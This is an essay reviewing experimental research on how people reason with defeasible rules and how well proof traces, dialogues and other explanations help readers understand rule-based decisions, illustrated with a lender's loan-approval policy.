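The lender approves the applicant with the recent default and the guarantor because r3 beats r2. The approval carries the tag +∂, just as it does for an applicant with no default on file. Researchers call this recovery reinstatement. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people's confidence in a conclusion recovers as completely. They worked with Dung's theory of arguments.

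Twenty people in Dubai rated conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). In one problem, they read that Alex's car battery is not working, so the car will halt. They then read an objection that the battery was changed today, so it works. Finally, they read a reply that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery. Across six such problems, average confidence in the first conclusion fell from 5.9 to 4.0 after the objection and rose only to 5.2 after the reply.

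*New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* (Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, 2021) repeated the test with 130 people and found the same pattern. Their confidence was 5.61 at the start and 5.21 after the reply.

Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that people suppress their doubts for the sake of an experiment, and that hearing one objection brings out the others. The newer study tested this in two ways, each with another 130 people, and neither result supported it. One group saw all three arguments at once, so no objection could come as a surprise, and gave an average rating of 5.12, about the same as before. The other group first read the general rules behind the arguments. Their ratings were higher throughout, but confidence still recovered only in part.

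Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest instead that readers may not see the conflicts as the experimenters do. "The battery works" and "the battery does not work" contradict each other, so a reader may think that each argument attacks the other. Under that interpretation, the theory no longer fully supports the first conclusion, and a lower rating is appropriate. Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume found that some people do interpret such examples this way. A stated priority such as r3 > r2 removes the uncertainty from the theory, but a reader who never sees the priority may still be unsure.

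Rahwan and colleagues conclude that a program trying to persuade people should avoid raising objections, even ones it can answer. That advice doesn't suit a lender's trace, which has to include r2 to show why the guarantor matters. It is also reasonable for people to be slightly less confident in this approval, since it depends on the guarantor.

### Reasoning by cases

In a second experiment with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared this ordinary reinstatement with a more complicated kind. Someone objects to a conclusion by saying that Cody is a bird. One reply is that Cody is a rabbit, and another is that he is a cat. The replies cannot both be true, but either would answer the objection. Confidence in the conclusion recovered about as much as it did after a single reply, whether or not people thought one reply was better. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed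 a modest difference.

Defeasible logic does not reason this way. Suppose two credit registers disagree about where an applicant defaulted:

```
y1:  register_A     ⇒  default_north
y2:  register_B     ⇒  ¬default_north
y3:  register_B     ⇒  default_south
y4:  register_A     ⇒  ¬default_south
y5:  default_north  ⇒  recent_default
y6:  default_south  ⇒  recent_default
```

A loan officer may reason that the applicant defaulted either way. The logic can prove neither *default_north* nor *default_south*, so it discards y5 and y6 and cannot prove *recent_default*. If the applicant has a stable income and low debt, the blocking logic approves the loan, while the propagating one leaves the case undecided. The trace would be correct, but the officer would probably think the program had overlooked something.

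It is less clear that the officer is right. The philosopher John Horty wrote in 2002 that most people he had informally asked were suspicious of conclusions that rest on two conflicting arguments. Registers that contradict each other may both be unreliable. To count such a default, the lender has to add a rule saying so.

A study from Cape Town found further signs that people reason by cases. Baker, Denny and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning*, tested general principles that the logicians Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor proposed for defeasible reasoning. One, called Or, is reasoning by cases: if a conclusion normally follows from A, and also from B, it normally follows from "A or B". People answered yes or no to questions about everyday situations, and to the same questions with letters in place of the content. The survey included four principles on which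 defeasible logic has something to say:

| Principle | Meaning | Accepted, everyday content | Accepted, letters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Or | reasoning by cases | 75.9% | 58.6% |
| Transitivity | if A normally leads to B, and B to C, then A leads to C | 72.4% | 65.5% |
| Rational Monotonicity | new information overturns a conclusion only if people expected the opposite of that information | 72.4% | 6.9% |
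| Contraposition | if A normally leads to B, then not-B leads to not-A | 17.2% | 41.4% |

Defeasible logic also chains rules together as long as nothing opposes a step, but it does not reverse them. Most participants agreed with it on both points. The drop from 72.4 to 6.9 per cent suggests that people judged the everyday version of Rational Monotonicity by its content, not its form.

Baker and colleagues tested five of the Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor principles and report that one, Or, passed in both forms. The result is limited because they discarded the responses on two of the five, having worded the questions wrongly. A principle passed if at least 50 per cent of answers were "yes", a threshold they call arbitrary, and they counted the answers of only 29 people.

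### Exceptions that nobody has ruled out

In 1989, the psychologist Ruth Byrne told people that if Lisa has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that Lisa has an essay to write. From this, 96 per cent concluded that she would study late in the library. When Byrne added "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38 per cent did, although the addition gave no reason to think that the library was closed.

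Hecham, Bisquert and Croitoru (2018), in *On a Flexible Representation for Defeasible Reasoning Variants*, examined this result in defeasible logic itself. They included the background knowledge that a closed library normally keeps Lisa away:

```
l1:  essay   ⇒  library
l2:  open    ⇒  library
l3:  ¬open   ⇒  ¬library

l3 > l1
```

The only fact is *essay*. Nothing shows that the library is closed, so rule l3 is discarded and all the standard variants conclude *library*, which most of Byrne's participants did not. Hecham and colleagues suggest that people treat an exception as possible when it would win if it applied. They define a variant in which such an exception leaves the conclusion open even if nothing supports the exception.

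If the lender used Hecham and colleagues' variant, it would no longer approve an applicant known only to have a stable income and low debt, because r2 outranks r1 and might apply. It would approve the applicant once the file contained ¬*recent_default*, meaning that someone had checked and found no recent default. A stable explanation built on r1 requires the same check. The variant reproduces Byrne's result, but nobody has tested it on new cases. Hecham and colleagues built it on ambiguity blocking with team defeat for simplicity, and note that there is no proof that people reason that way.

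People may instead have understood the two statements about Lisa as a single rule, *essay*, *open* ⇒ *library*. The standard logic then yields no conclusion either, because *open* is unproved. In that case the logic matches people's answers, and the difference comes from how an encoder translates the statements into rules.

### Readers who rank things differently

Priorities often express values, and readers may hold different ones. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments with students in Argentina. They tested a theory in which an attack fails if the attacked argument promotes a more important value. In the first experiment, 64 students considered the case of a diabetic who has lost her insulin and enters an absent acquaintance's house to take some. They identified the values behind each argument, such as the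 right to life or to property, ranked those values, and chose the winning arguments.

Across the experiments, the importance people gave to the values predicted which arguments they accepted, but their views on which argument attacked or defeated which did not. People often saw several values in one argument, and some changed their ranking of the values to suit the conclusion they favoured. A lender's trace may therefore convince only readers who share the ranking r2 > r1, however clearly it shows the steps.

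Researchers also disagree about whether the logic should change to fit such findings. Jeff Pelletier and Renée Elio argued that the correct answers in default reasoning are whatever ordinary people conclude. Ford rejects this because so many people's answers rest on mistakes. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues add that people also reason poorly about probability, and nobody revises probability theory for that reason. They instead want a theory to use concepts people find natural, such as arguments and objections, so that people can follow its standards.

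## When do these explanations help people?

Suppose the lender sends the whole trace of the refusal to the applicant with the recent default. The applicant may understand the policy better, perhaps well enough to predict how it would treat somebody else. The trace may save time, please the applicant or increase trust in the lender. It may also lead to a better decision, such as looking for a guarantor instead of paying off debts that were already low.

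These outcomes don't always go together. An applicant can like a letter and misread it, or trust a lender whose records are wrong. Researchers usually measure only one or two of these outcomes. If people prefer an explanation, that is only weak evidence that they understand it or act on it sensibly.

### Reading defeasible proofs

Kontopoulos and colleagues ran the most direct test, using VProofH, their display for proofs in defeasible logic. They recruited 17 people, mostly postgraduates taking a course on the Semantic Web, and gave them a short lecture on the logic. Each person then used three versions of the display: a tree with text, a graph with text, and the full version with all three. Each version came with eight tasks, such as finding the pairs of rules in which one outranked the other or working out why a particular rule had failed.

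Median times were shortest with the full version on all eight tasks. People also gave more correct answers with it than with the tree and text (p = 0.001), but the advantage over the graph and text could have been due to chance (p = 0.134). The tree was better for finding a particular rule, and the graph for judging the size of a proof and understanding how its parts fitted together.

The speed statistics are weaker than they look because they compare eight medians per version, one for each task. They show that the advantage held across tasks, but not that it held across people. Each version also had its own rule base, so an easier rule base could explain part of the difference. Everybody saw a proof in some form, so the experiment cannot show whether a proof is more useful than a bare answer. It also cannot show whether people could read a proof without the lecture.

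The rest of the evidence comes from explanations closely related to these traces but covering conflicts that no priority settles, rules without conflicts, proofs in classical logic, or statistical models.

### A dialogue or a single reason

In *An empirical evaluation of argumentation in explaining inconsistency tolerant query answering*, Hecham, Arioua and colleagues (2017) used small, contradictory sets of facts. In one, Jude is a snake and also a puma, although nothing can be both. Snakes wear sunglasses and pumas wear running shoes. The program considers every consistent subset of the facts to which no other fact can be added without a contradiction, and accepts only what follows from all of these subsets. Jude is a snake in one subset and a puma in another, so the program concludes neither that Jude wears sunglasses nor that Jude wears running shoes. Defeasible logic gives a similar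 result when two opposing rules have no priority between them.

The participants, all first-year computer science students, read the facts, the question whether Jude wears sunglasses, and the program's answer, "no", with an explanation. One group got a single reason, that Jude is a puma. The other group read a short conversation in which Alice objects that Jude is a snake, and Bob replies that Jude is a puma and that nobody can be both. Everyone then had to say whether Jude wears running shoes, and the correct answer was again "no". Each person worked through seven such cases.

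Some readers of the dialogue complained that Bob asserted things that were not certain. Hecham and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with new students, in which Bob says that Jude is "possibly" a puma. These are the shares of correct answers:

| | People | Single reason | Dialogue | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 84 | 69.3% | 67.1% | 0.65 |
| Experiment 2, with "possibly" | 38 | 58.5% | 77.3% | 0.0012 |

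They conclude that a dialogue works better if it makes the speaker's intent clear. But the single reason was worded the same way in both experiments, and its readers' score still fell by almost 11 points, about as much as the dialogue readers' score rose. The 21 people who read the single reason in the second experiment may have been weaker at the task. They scored 58.5 per cent, barely better than the 57.1 per cent they would have scored by answering "no" every time.

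The printed p-value of 0.0012 is also too low. Treating the 266 answers as coming from 266 different people gives the same value, so the test apparently ignored that each person answered seven times. Someone who misunderstands one case will probably misunderstand the next. If the correlation between answers from the same person were 0.3, for example, the p-value would be about 0.05.

Besides using the word "possibly", Bob says in the revised dialogue that, since both descriptions are possible, it is safer to assume that Jude is not wearing sunglasses. That sentence gives the reader the principle needed for the next question. The single reason, "because Jude is a puma", leaves the principle out and even suggests the wrong answer about the running shoes. I suspect that Bob's sentence helped the participants more than the conversational form did, especially as they only read the dialogue and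 could not ask questions. If so, a refusal letter that states the priority behind the decision may not need a conversation around it.

In the second experiment, correct answers took 11.0 seconds on average after the dialogue and 16.6 seconds after the single reason, but the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

#### Asking "why?" and "why not?"

Xu, Collenette and colleagues (2023), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems*, tested a real exchange between a person and a program that gives advice about Covid restrictions. The program stores each deduction as a tree, and a user who disagrees with the advice can ask "why?" or "why not?" about one step at a time. After a "why not?", the program asks what the user's own belief is based on, to narrow down where the two differ.

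In one scenario, the program advises Sarah to isolate because she has met somebody with Covid and has not taken a test. The user has a rule that anyone with a negative PCR result has taken a test, but the program lacks it. The dialogue is meant to lead the user to the missing rule. The researchers prove that the dialogue always ends and finds a difference if there is one.

The volunteers were 24 staff and students of a computer science department, and each tried two scenarios. Of the volunteers, 83.3 per cent preferred the dialogue to the proof tree and 75 per cent called it easy. *Explanation through Dialogue for Reasoning Systems* (Xu, 2023) lists the user's ability to find the mismatch as a measure of success, but the published figures report only the volunteers' opinions. The volunteers also used a plain text terminal, which computer scientists tolerate better than most people. The trees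 had fewer than ten levels and the rules had no priorities, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on a policy like the lender's.

#### Understanding more without noticing it

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, measured understanding directly, although for a statistical model. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 200 members of the public. One group read a report with every available explanation of a prediction. The other group chose questions from a list and got the answers one at a time.

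Participants first judged ten people using only common sense. They then studied the model's predictions with the explanations, and finally guessed the model's prediction for each of the same ten people. The group that chose its own questions guessed more accurately (p = 0.004). A randomly chosen member of that group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other group about 65 per cent of the time.

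The two groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood the model or in how confident they were. A questionnaire about preferences, like the one Xu and colleagues used, could have missed this gain.

The people who understood the model best often asked what would happen if one attribute changed and everything else stayed the same. The refused applicant, for example, could ask "what if I had a guarantor?" Asking about particular attributes had a correlation of 0.51 with understanding, but this does not prove that the questions caused the understanding, because quicker learners may also ask more. Both the best and the worst performers rated the answers to the "what if" question as the least useful.

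Mindlin and colleagues analysed data from only 107 of their 200 participants. They excluded people who failed attention checks, finished too quickly, or justified their final answers by an attribute that the researchers had made up at random. The form of explanation may have influenced those justifications, so the exclusions could have changed one group more than the other.

### How much to show

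A full trace can be long, and a lender has to choose which lines to print. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested three ways of shortening the proofs of a program that detects events such as illegal fishing:

- removing trivial logical steps and repetitions of facts already given
- removing the rules that connect facts to conclusions
- removing background knowledge, such as the height of a normal temperature

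The researchers recruited 123 people through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks and kept the answers of 111. Each person compared six pairs of explanations, one shorter and one longer, for events at sea or in the weather, and rated on a seven-point scale whether each explanation was understandable, detailed enough, satisfying, complete and trustworthy.

People usually rated the longer version higher, but when it differed only by including trivial steps, 65 per cent said it contained no helpful additional information. Rules were worth keeping because readers used them to connect the facts. Opinions on background knowledge varied by case. A line saying that 35 degrees is more than 25 added nothing to a heatwave warning, but details of wind speeds helped readers understand why a cyclone would cause damage.

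Five people with a defence background gave similar ratings for the cases at sea. One of them was glad to see the rule defining "illegal fishing activities", because these can include activities that don't involve fish. An applicant might also be surprised by what a lender counts as a "recent" default, so it helps to print definitions that differ from ordinary usage.

The ratings measure satisfaction, and participants didn't have to use the explanations for any task. The researchers also accepted any difference with a p-value below 0.1 and tested five questions on each of many pairs, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

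Another experiment appears to suggest the opposite. For *In the Head of the Beholder* (2022), Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues interviewed 16 students who knew some logic. Each student read four proofs of surprising medical conclusions, such as that amputating a finger counts as amputating the whole hand. One proof was a long text, one a short text, one a long tree and one a short tree. The students rated the short proofs as easier. When they ranked the formats from 1 (easiest) to 4, the short tree had a median rank of 1.5 and the long text had a median rank of 3.5.

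The two results are compatible because Alrabbaa and colleagues shortened their proofs by omitting or merging easy steps, which Blom's participants did not miss when they were left out. A letter to the refused applicant can likewise merge the two lines that prove the default, one with certainty and one defeasibly, but it should keep r2 and its priority over r1.

### Why so many tests find no difference

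Alrabbaa and colleagues then tested whether the formats people prefer also help them answer questions. In one study, 173 people worked with proofs about invented things, such as "luxis" and "kakes", so that they could not rely on what they already knew. They saw some proofs as trees and others as text, and could open some step by step. They ranked trees above text, a preference that came mostly from those who did better on a standard reasoning test. But no format led to more correct answers.

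The questions were too hard to reveal much. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, and most participants had never worked with logic. The researchers then simplified the proofs, replaced the invented words with letters and gave 108 new people either trees or text. The average score was 2.30 out of 6. They had also expected people with different levels of reasoning ability to need different formats. Ability had predicted scores in the two earlier online studies, but it did not here, and they dropped the planned comparison.

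Four years later, Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *In the Heart of the Beholder*, reported four more studies. The first concerned explanations of why a statement does *not* follow. A vegetarian pizza has only vegetarian ingredients, for example, but a list of a pizza's vegetarian ingredients doesn't prove that the pizza is vegetarian, because it may have others. One group of students saw a counterexample, a situation in which everything stated is true and the conclusion is false. A second group saw what one would have to add to make the conclusion follow. A third group got no explanation. The average scores out of 24 were:

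| Explanation | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18 | 21.17 |
| counterexample | 24 | 21.54 |
| missing statements | 21 | 20.81 |

This time the questions were too easy, and students without an explanation did as well as the others. The researchers also recruited only 63 participants, though they had calculated that they needed 158.

Another study tested whether a program can hide the steps that a reader already knows. Each of 95 online participants studied two proofs about invented worlds, one after watching a video that covered about half of the proof's steps and one without preparation. The proofs started folded up, and the researchers recorded how many clicks people used to open them, how long people took, and how difficult they found the questions. The video made no measurable difference to any of these.

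To find out why, Borgwardt and colleagues repeated the study with seven people who knew some logic and interviewed them afterwards. Some had answered enough of the questions from their wording, without opening the proof. Others had opened everything because they doubted what the video had told them. The instructions also conflicted, since participants had to understand the proof but open it only where necessary. The number of clicks therefore did not measure how much explanation a person needed.

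These failures are weak evidence that explanations are useless, because a test that is too hard, too easy or answerable without the proof will find no difference even if there is one. But they are a reason for lenders to doubt that a tidy tree is easier to understand just because customers say they like it. Borgwardt and colleagues advise trying the questions on a few people first, supervising participants instead of sending them a link, and asking them to explain their answers. They also suggest recruiting people who know the logic. That would suit a test of tools for rule authors, but explanations for loan applicants need to be tested on ordinary readers, in plain sentences.

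### Trust and wrong advice

Explanations change people's trust more easily than their understanding. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports experiments with a mock version of a program that the Dutch police use to advise the public. In the first, with 717 people, some participants read how the program works, some read the reason for its recommendation, and some read both. Each kind of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions for getting the result one wants, much like telling a refused applicant to find a guarantor.

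The researchers conclude that any form of explanation strengthens trust, possibly because people appreciate the government's effort. Trust may therefore be a poor measure of how good an explanation is. If the effort alone matters, a lender's vague paragraph about "various factors" could earn as much trust as an exact trace. An applicant is also better off with less trust if the recorded default belongs to somebody else.

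Professionals may respond differently. Selten (2021) tested a mock algorithm on 124 street-level police officers, with and without explanations. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports that the explanations had no effect on the officers' trust, and that officers followed the advice when it agreed with their own judgement. A loan officer who behaves the same way would catch some of the program's mistakes, but would also ignore a correct trace that contradicts a prejudice.

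An explanation can also make people accept wrong advice. Selten and colleagues cite a 2021 study by van der Waa and others in which explanations persuaded users to follow incorrect recommendations. In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people do tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, with advice from a program about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the person and the program more accurate together.

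In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. Adding explanations made no significant difference. Most of this research concerns statistical models, whose explanations rarely let a reader check the answer. For example, a highlighted word in a review shows what influenced the model, but the reader still has to judge the review.

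In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with the help of an AI system that sometimes gave a wrong route. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the route easy to check. Rule traces should help in the same way, because anyone can check that r2 applies to a recent default and that r2 outranks r1.

But that check covers only the logic, not the facts or the encoding of the policy. An applicant knows whether the default is real, while a loan officer sees only the entry *recent_default*, so officers may be more likely than applicants to rely on a wrong trace. The lender could reduce this risk by printing each fact's source and date beside it so that officers can look it up.

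### Readers with something to do

According to *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police* (Borg and Bex, 2021), explanations are meant to help users understand and trust a system, and to help experts verify that it works as intended. The best evidence of regular use comes from the experts.

*Understanding Rulelog Computations in Silk* (2013) describes Silk, a system for writing defeasible rules. Its explanations mark which items are facts, arguments or priorities. A statement in Silk can be false or undefined because other rules have defeated the rules for it, so authors often need help to see why. The knowledge engineers who wrote the rules used the explanations so heavily that producing them quickly became critical. Silk had originally created extra rules just to record explanations, 98 of them for one rule, and its developers changed it to build an explanation only when someone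 asks for it. This is the developers' own account, not an experiment, but it describes people who chose to use explanations in their work.

Borgwardt and colleagues observed something similar among 18 regular users of Protégé, a program for editing formal definitions. The users had to repair sets of definitions that did not imply an expected conclusion, such as that a pizza called American Hot is spicy. They worked first without help, then with counterexamples, then with suggestions of what to add. Sixteen preferred the suggestions to no help, and 15 preferred the counterexamples to no help. Ten preferred the suggestions to the counterexamples, and six preferred the counterexamples. These are again preferences, and the study did not measure whether the repairs improved.

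Still, there is good reason to expect explanations to help the author of a rule set, who knows what the answer should have been and can act on what the explanation shows. If the lender's programmer had forgotten the priority r2 > r1, a trace showing that both rules apply and nothing ranks them would point directly to the repair. A customer who expected the approval and received it has much less use for the trace.

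Whether a conclusion surprises readers may matter as much as their expertise. Xu and colleagues designed their dialogue for people who disagree with the program, because someone who disagrees has a particular step to look for. The refused applicant usually disagrees, and has to find out whether to contest the fact, the rule or the ranking.

*ABDA-NL* (2026) presents a tool with features that would suit this task. The user selects a conclusion and reads, in ordinary English, the challenges to it and the defences against them. A switch beside each assumption and defeasible rule suspends it, so the user can see what would change. The tool also lists pairs of rules with contradictory conclusions and lets the user prefer one or make them equal. With the loan policy, an applicant could suspend r2 and see the approval return. The applicant would then know what to argue about, but not whether the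 default in the file is real.

None of the experiments described above measured whether a refused person could find a mistake and get it corrected. A lender could test this by giving volunteers refusals with one planted error each, such as a default from the wrong person's record or a missing rule about guarantors. Some volunteers would get only the decision, some a list of feature scores, and some the trace. The lender would count how many errors each group found and how often people disputed correct refusals.
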